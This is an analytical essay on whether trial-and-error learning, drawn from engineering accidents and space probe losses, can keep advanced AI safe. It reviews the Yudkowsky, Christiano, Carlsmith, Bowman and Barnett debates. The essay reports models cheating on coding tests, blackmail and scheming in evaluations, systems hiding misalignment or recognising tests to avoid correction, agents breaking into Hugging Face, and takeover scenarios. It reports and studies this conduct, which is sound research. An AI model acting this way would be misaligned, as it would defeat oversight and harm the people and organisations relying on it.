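Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on his theory, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four by itself. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, and more than half the core melted.

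Testing each part cannot rule out such accidents, and there are too many combinations of parts to test them all. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs that could fail together and about 41 billion sets of four, and only a few of these combinations are dangerous.

Perrow also explains why a clean record can mislead. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as bad, but each time another condition for catastrophe was missing, such as the wrong wind or a crowd nearby. By the $3/n$ rule, 17 releases without a disaster are still consistent with about a one in six chance that the next one causes a disaster.

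Perrow concluded that people should abandon the worst of these systems, shrink them or redesign them completely. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call this too pessimistic. They agree with him that backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they say that Perrow considers no remedy except backups, when engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers loosen the coupling by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't have to predict every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats, help regardless of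 the cause.

This is a good reply, although Perrow's own options include redesign, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of a rival school of researchers who hold that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems almost without accidents. These researchers often cite air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers, where operators can usually delay or divert a flight. Such systems are loosely coupled, so their safety records do not show that good management is enough in tightly coupled ones.

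Perrow's two properties also help explain the nuclear cases. Lady Godiva was extremely tightly coupled, but it was a bare metal sphere, simple enough for physicists to predict most of what it would do. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power rapidly, and its operators did not understand how steam, xenon and control rods interacted. However, Perrow does not count Chernobyl as a true system accident, because he thinks the people responsible made large and avoidable mistakes.

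### The cost of forbidding trials

Some trials may be too dangerous to allow, but the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought it was also dangerous to forbid anything that nobody has proved safe, a policy he mocked as "trial without error". His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* argues that people usually become safer by taking small risks, learning from the errors and recovering. The same technology can both harm and protect, and nobody discovers all its benefits without using it.

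Suppose, for example, that a new kind of brake would save 100 lives a year but has a 1% chance of having a hidden defect that would kill 500 people before a recall. Introducing it now would cause five deaths on average, whereas waiting a year to prove that it has no defect would result in 100 deaths that the brake could have prevented.

Rules that demand complete safety also tend to become unworkable. The Delaney Clause, an American law, bans any food additive that causes cancer in animals, no matter how small the amount or how large the benefit. Morone and Woodhouse wrote in the 1980s that officials rarely applied it, because chemists could by then find traces of something questionable in almost all foods.

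Wildavsky accepted some exceptions. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, reports that he favoured prevention when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and trial and error when either kind of knowledge is missing. But people may be unable to recover from a danger they understand poorly, and Short objects that some environmental damage may have a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. If the worst case in the brake example were 50 million deaths, even a one in 10,000 chance of it would mean 5,000 deaths on average, and the harm from a year's delay would look small by comparison.

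Wildavsky also argued that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers, since society keeps getting safer. But according to Short, some of this improvement came from governments that monitored public health and acted in advance. The safety record also has the gap Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument, because only a society that has survived can look back on its past. And the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who benefit from the lesson, as was the case for the islanders of Rongelap.

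The regulation of gene splicing took a middle course between the two policies. After Asilomar, biologists tested the worst outcomes they could think of in the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. Morone and Woodhouse note that no single test was meant to prove the research safe. Each one reduced a particular uncertainty, and officials then relaxed the rules a little. This approach addresses Wildavsky's complaint about lost benefits better than a ban does, but it works only where someone can produce the feared outcome on a small, survivable scale.

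### Obstacles and expenses

People can overcome some difficulties in testing by spending more money, waiting longer or moving further away. Airbus had to destroy a wing, Los Alamos had to put its operators a quarter of a mile from the reactor, and regulators needed decades to learn about insecticides. These difficulties made learning more expensive or slower but didn't prevent it. Exponential growth doesn't prevent learning either, provided that something reliably stops it while the damage is still small, as heat did in the critical experiments and a network message did at Xerox.

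Trial and error does not work when an irreparable loss could reach everything at stake before anyone corrects the error. If a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, no amount of money would have made a second attempt possible. Hidden failures are just as serious an obstacle, because repeating a test that cannot reveal a fault only makes people more confident. Test results that do not hold in use are also as serious. De Havilland could have run its test section through another 18,000 cycles without learning how long a new cabin would last.

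A large enough expense can become an obstacle. An experiment on eight billion mice is possible in principle, but nobody will ever run it. A good theory can turn an obstacle back into an expense, as it did for the physicists who calculated that the air would not ignite. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, society has tended to manage risks better, and with less controversy, when people know how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new. But the theory needs its own support. The planners of Castle Bravo also had a theory, and they were wrong about where the debris would go.

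Designers can change several of the features that decide whether trial and error works. Curtiss's weakened bacteria and the Xerox worm's stop message both reduced the damage a failure could do before anyone corrected it. It is much harder to make a test informative when the system can recognise that it is being tested. A more realistic test helps only until the system finds another difference between the test and real use, and the testers may not know which difference it has found.

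## Does trial and error carry over to advanced AI?

When a space probe fails near Mars, nobody gets hurt, but engineers can't retrieve and repair it. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses two such losses in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to explain why he expects trial and error to fail with advanced AI. The engineers' own reports on the two probes mostly support him but differ from his account in some instructive ways.

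### Three space probes

NASA lost contact with the Viking 1 lander in November 1982 after what it calls a faulty command. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains why one bad command could end contact. The lander had two radio receivers, but one had already failed. The other worked only through the high-gain antenna, which has to point at Earth, so engineers could reach the lander only if its program aimed that antenna correctly. (Controllers had switched off the Viking orbiter in 1980, although Yudkowsky says the antenna pointed at it.) Engineers tried for four months to restore contact and then gave up. They could still send corrections until that November, but the lander had less protection against a bad one than when it landed.

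The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) concluded that the spacecraft most probably broke while pressurising its fuel tanks, three days before its engine was due to fire. Yudkowsky says instead that it exploded when the engine restarted. In the board's explanation, oxidiser had seeped past valves into the tubing over eleven months and met fuel there. The spacecraft had switched off its transmitter for a few minutes to protect it from shock, so it sent no data about the failure. The board considered about 60 possible failures and reached its conclusion by elimination. Laboratory tests supported the conclusion but did not prove it.

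Mars Observer's managers originally planned to pressurise its tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 they postponed the step until the probe reached Mars, because other spacecraft had run into trouble after pressurising early, according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). Valves meant to hold for five days now had to hold for eleven months. The change was meant to avoid repeating earlier failures, but it probably helped destroy the spacecraft.

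The board also criticised what space engineers call heritage, the practice of trusting hardware because it worked on earlier missions. Mars Observer's design came from military weather satellites. Some of its systems had changed so much that their record no longer applied, and others had never had to survive a three-year interplanetary mission. The board found no direct link between this weakness and the loss of the spacecraft. AI developers make a similar inference when they expect a new model to behave like the last one because they trained both in much the same way.

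Space engineers sometimes succeed at the first real attempt. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes a sensor his former colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there beforehand, but it worked.

The engineers knew exactly what the sensor had to measure and what conditions it would meet. They could predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and they compared those predictions with detailed measurements from tests under heat, vacuum, radiation and vibration. A mismatch would have shown that they had left something out, as a mismatch with strain gauge readings does for a wing. The sensor shows that a first try can succeed when people understand the system well enough, although one success can't show how often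 this method works, and Byrnes did not work on the sensor.

### Why early lessons might not be enough

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but that a bad enough mistake with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. He thought people would work out how to build such systems safely within about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. His pessimism comes from the lack of retries and time.

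A project can allow only one try even if most of its parts allow many. Yudkowsky's example is a new shoe company, which can redesign its shoes many times but fails when its investors' money runs out. Similarly, developers can correct thousands of faults in their models and still fail at the first critical try.

He also gave a rough argument in 2022 for why weaker systems might not reveal most of the problems. At some level of ability, an AI might work out that it should look better behaved than it is, to avoid correction. Nobody knows how early this would happen. If it happens after about half the problems have appeared, the other half will first appear in systems that already have a reason to hide them.

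John Wentworth argued in the same year that trial and error can fail without any deception. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but also stop the software from reporting others, so the count falls while customers have as much trouble as before. Training on human feedback can have the same effect, because it removes the faults that people notice and rewards answers whose faults they miss. People may also never ask the right question. In another example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody asks whether the design could also be used to make a bomb.

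One critic replied that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so the outcome depends on the balance. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible faults anyway because their customers complain, which leaves the hidden ones as the main danger. Leaded petrol, one of his historical examples, partly supports each side. It immediately made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to show. People eventually discovered the harm, as they did with early insecticides, but only because they had survived it.

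### Can developers borrow the engineers' methods?

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when Byrnes replied to him, thought that safety practices from other engineering fields would be enough. In posts from 2021 and 2022 that Byrnes quotes, Achiam called rejecting those practices one of the dumbest mistakes that smart people had ever made. He wanted developers to write specifications hundreds of pages long that describe how a system should behave in each use and how much error is acceptable.

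One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that developers already write long specifications for today's chatbots, but Byrnes was thinking of a system that could found and run a company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Developers could instead list what the system must not do, but a system that follows only the letter of the list can look for loopholes, and if it follows the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Byrnes says nobody knows how to build a system that reliably follows either the letter or the spirit.

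Another reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks first. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Achiam's specifications still let testers check whether a model does what its developer intended in the situations they cover. But they can't show how the model will behave in a situation nobody has foreseen, and the first critical try is likely to be such a situation.

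Byrnes also doubts that developers could avoid the problem by making their models more capable in small steps. If people fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it does not help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful, and so on. Each test would show only that the bomb being tested had not ignited the atmosphere, and the first bomb that did ignite it would kill everyone.

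Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago was able to approach criticality safely in small steps when it built the first reactor, because its neutron counts rose predictably long before the danger point. The physicists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere could calculate how fast hot air would gain and lose energy, which was better than setting off a series of explosions. Small steps can therefore give warning when something measurable changes on the way to the failure and people understand the system well enough to interpret the change. AI developers have many measurements, but they can't use any of them to determine how close a model is to a dangerous failure, as Fermi's group could use neutron counts to determine how close the reactor was to criticality.

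### The case for learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted much of the pessimists' argument. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, or possibly months. He also thought companies could probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures would not force them to solve it in time. He thought no existing plan was very likely to work without many rounds of correction.

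But Christiano expects much smaller jumps than Yudkowsky does. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow, so good behaviour has to carry over only to a slightly more capable system each time, not from a weak system to a far stronger one. Researchers can also study deception in systems that are still bad at it. Deception may hide all the other problems until researchers solve it, and solving it would make them visible again. Christiano also expects AI to speed up safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than producing one.

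Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, restated a similar view in 2026 in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks each level of AI ability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks called his dispute with Yudkowsky quantitative, and said the essay had not changed his mind about the quantity.

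In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to drawing a sharp line between AI too weak to resist correction and AI too strong to correct. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can still notice and fix problems. They say that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing those problems in later versions.

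Yudkowsky replies that gradual change helps only if people can correct mistakes fast enough to keep up with it. His example is the fall of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the next.

Barnett and colleagues have a stake in this dispute because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make no testable predictions about existing systems, which is a reasonable objection to anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. But their own evidence has a similar gap, because none of the systems OpenAI corrected, up to and including GPT-5, was capable of stopping it. That record can't show that the same method would work on a system that was capable of doing so.

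### When would a critical try happen?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between whether people will ever face a critical try, meaning one whose failure they could not recover from, and how likely they would be to fail it. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but hardly anyone worries because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that people got the moon landing right the first time, after learning enough from safer attempts.

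For AI, Carlsmith identifies the critical try with the first time AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they chose to. At that point, people's survival would depend on what the systems wanted. He distinguishes four ways this could come about:

| Who could take over | What would have to go wrong | How people might avoid being in this position |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
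| Several systems working together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI to guard against other AI, and keep the systems from coordinating |
| Many systems acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Very difficult, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Many systems acting separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power before people regain control | Notice and correct each case before the next |

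Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single AI system from ever being able to take over, and that they should try. But the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to use others, and those might then be able to take over together. He expects that some group of systems will eventually be able to do so if development continues. The messages that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged in 2026 make this concern more concrete. The incident mainly shows how hard it can be to keep agents apart. It is weaker evidence of what they would do together, because those agents were not mainly trying to gain power.

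### A plan to catch failures and try again

Sam Bowman's plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) openly relies on trial and error. The developer trains a model and examines it with many methods, such as reading its internal signals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.

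Bowman thinks that about half a dozen good, largely independent methods would be enough for the first AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. To get past them all, a model would have to hide its intentions in both its internal signals and its written reasoning, and also tell real opportunities from staged ones. He admits that this gives up on a confident, principled argument for safety, and says the depth of understanding would probably be closer to that of today's machine learning than to that of aerospace engineering.

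The plan also has a weakness that grows with repetition. Suppose a share $a$ of training attempts produce a well-aligned model, which always passes the tests, and a misaligned model passes with probability $e$. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

$$\frac{(1-a)e}{a+(1-a)e}$$

Suppose the tests miss one misaligned model in a hundred, so $e$ is 1%. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 50%. The developer doesn't know $a$, but the number of failed attempts is evidence about it. The first pass takes about two attempts on average in the first case and about fifty in the second. A developer whose first pass comes on the fiftieth attempt should therefore worry that the model is misaligned.

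The formula assumes that $e$ stays the same. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the warnings stop, as Wentworth's executive did with error messages, $e$ may rise as well. Bowman thinks that excellent and varied tests might keep working for thousands of rounds, but that an unlucky developer with only two or three methods could fail after a few rounds. He expects the whole approach to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about safety. He hopes that earlier models will be doing much of the research by then.

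### How the evidence of 2025 and 2026 bears on the dispute

Yudkowsky asks whether people will learn enough before the first critical try, while his critics mostly argue that they will learn a lot. People could learn a lot and still not learn enough, and much depends on how well lessons from one model apply to a more capable one.

There is good evidence that developers can find and reduce faults in systems that are not yet very dangerous. In tests, Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks and changed the training, which reduced the problem without eliminating it. Blackmail and scheming also appeared in tests of Claude Opus 4. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this behaviour as a sign of alien motives, while Barnett and colleagues reply that it is all too human. For trial and error, it matters more that the behaviour appeared while people could still study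 and correct it, as Christiano had expected. These findings are weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour in general, because nobody can count the cases that tests have missed.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the optimists in one respect, because the agents discussed what they were doing in their written reasoning and Anthropic could later reproduce part of the behaviour in a simulation. But Anthropic also said it had already described, in earlier models, the two faults behind its own incidents. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether lessons carry over to newer models, and it favours Yudkowsky. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have known about the faults without trying hard enough to remove them, which is a different problem from a fix that works on one model and fails on the next.

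Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests also strengthens the pessimists' case, because it fits Yudkowsky's warning that a capable AI will notice when an experiment is safe. But this ability does not show that the model had bad aims.

Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The incidents of 2026 don't really contradict him, because testers saw the behaviour before release, but the tests themselves harmed other organisations. His plan relies on testing to catch failures before they can do serious damage, so testing now needs its own safeguards.

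None of these models could have permanently prevented people from correcting it, so no observation so far settles whether the lessons will hold for a model that could. The evidence that early failures are visible and useful is fairly strong. The evidence that repairs keep working as models improve is much more limited and looks mixed.

### Smaller steps, more time and better measurements

If lessons from one model carry over only to similar models, developers could make each model only slightly more capable than the last, release it to a few users first, and wait until they understand its failures before building the next. Some safety researchers favour this approach because it would make problems easier to correct.

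Whether smaller steps reduce the total risk depends on how the risk shrinks with the step. Suppose going straight to a much stronger model carries a 30% chance of disaster. If ten smaller steps each carry a tenth of that risk, or 3%, the total is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

which is hardly an improvement. If each step carries only a hundredth of the original risk, or 0.3%, the total falls to about 3%. For the risk to fall that fast, people have to learn something at each step that makes the next one safer. Ten small steps taken without learning anything are about as dangerous as one large one.

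One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had seen war games run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will help build the next. If each try had a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in two independent tries would be about 56%. The reader suggests addressing the "first" and "critical" parts of a "first critical try" separately. Developers can make a try less like a first one by testing the system beforehand in very similar conditions without it detecting the test, and they can make it less critical by adding monitoring and backups so that people can recover from a failure.

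Slower development would also allow more rounds of correction. If it takes two months to find a fault, repair it and check the repair, a developer who builds a new model every year gets six rounds per model, compared with two for a developer who builds one every four months. Gradual release would help developers catch faults that appear only after long use or among many users. It would help less with a model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity, because people would learn nothing from waiting longer unless that opportunity came or they found another way to tell what the model would do.

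Better measurement could provide that other way. The same reader places much hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it could expose dangerous intentions before the model acts on them. This would give developers something closer to a neutron count. But they would have to avoid training models just to produce better readings, because that would teach the models to hide those intentions.

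Another reader doubted that a warning would change much, arguing that a company that caught a dangerous model would keep going for fear that a rival would catch up. In several of the war games, the AI systems told company leaders that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The leaders overruled them, citing competitors or China. The games show what the players thought companies would do, which is weaker evidence than what companies actually do.

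Bowman also treats competition as a limit on his plan. He does not expect developers to have time to fully understand alignment before they start using powerful systems. He says that how thoroughly a company should investigate a warning depends partly on whether its rivals are taking much greater risks. If alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, his plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

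Yudkowsky would rather nobody built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods. He says an aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, because careful testing can't make up for not knowing how such a virus would work. Christiano thought a general agreement not to build powerful AI would be a difficult policy problem, since governments have often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

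Companies do sometimes stop. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August 2026, more than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But that pause followed a failure that another company had detected and disclosed. A developer would face no such pressure from a hidden fault of the kind Wentworth described, and its rivals would have no reason to wait either.
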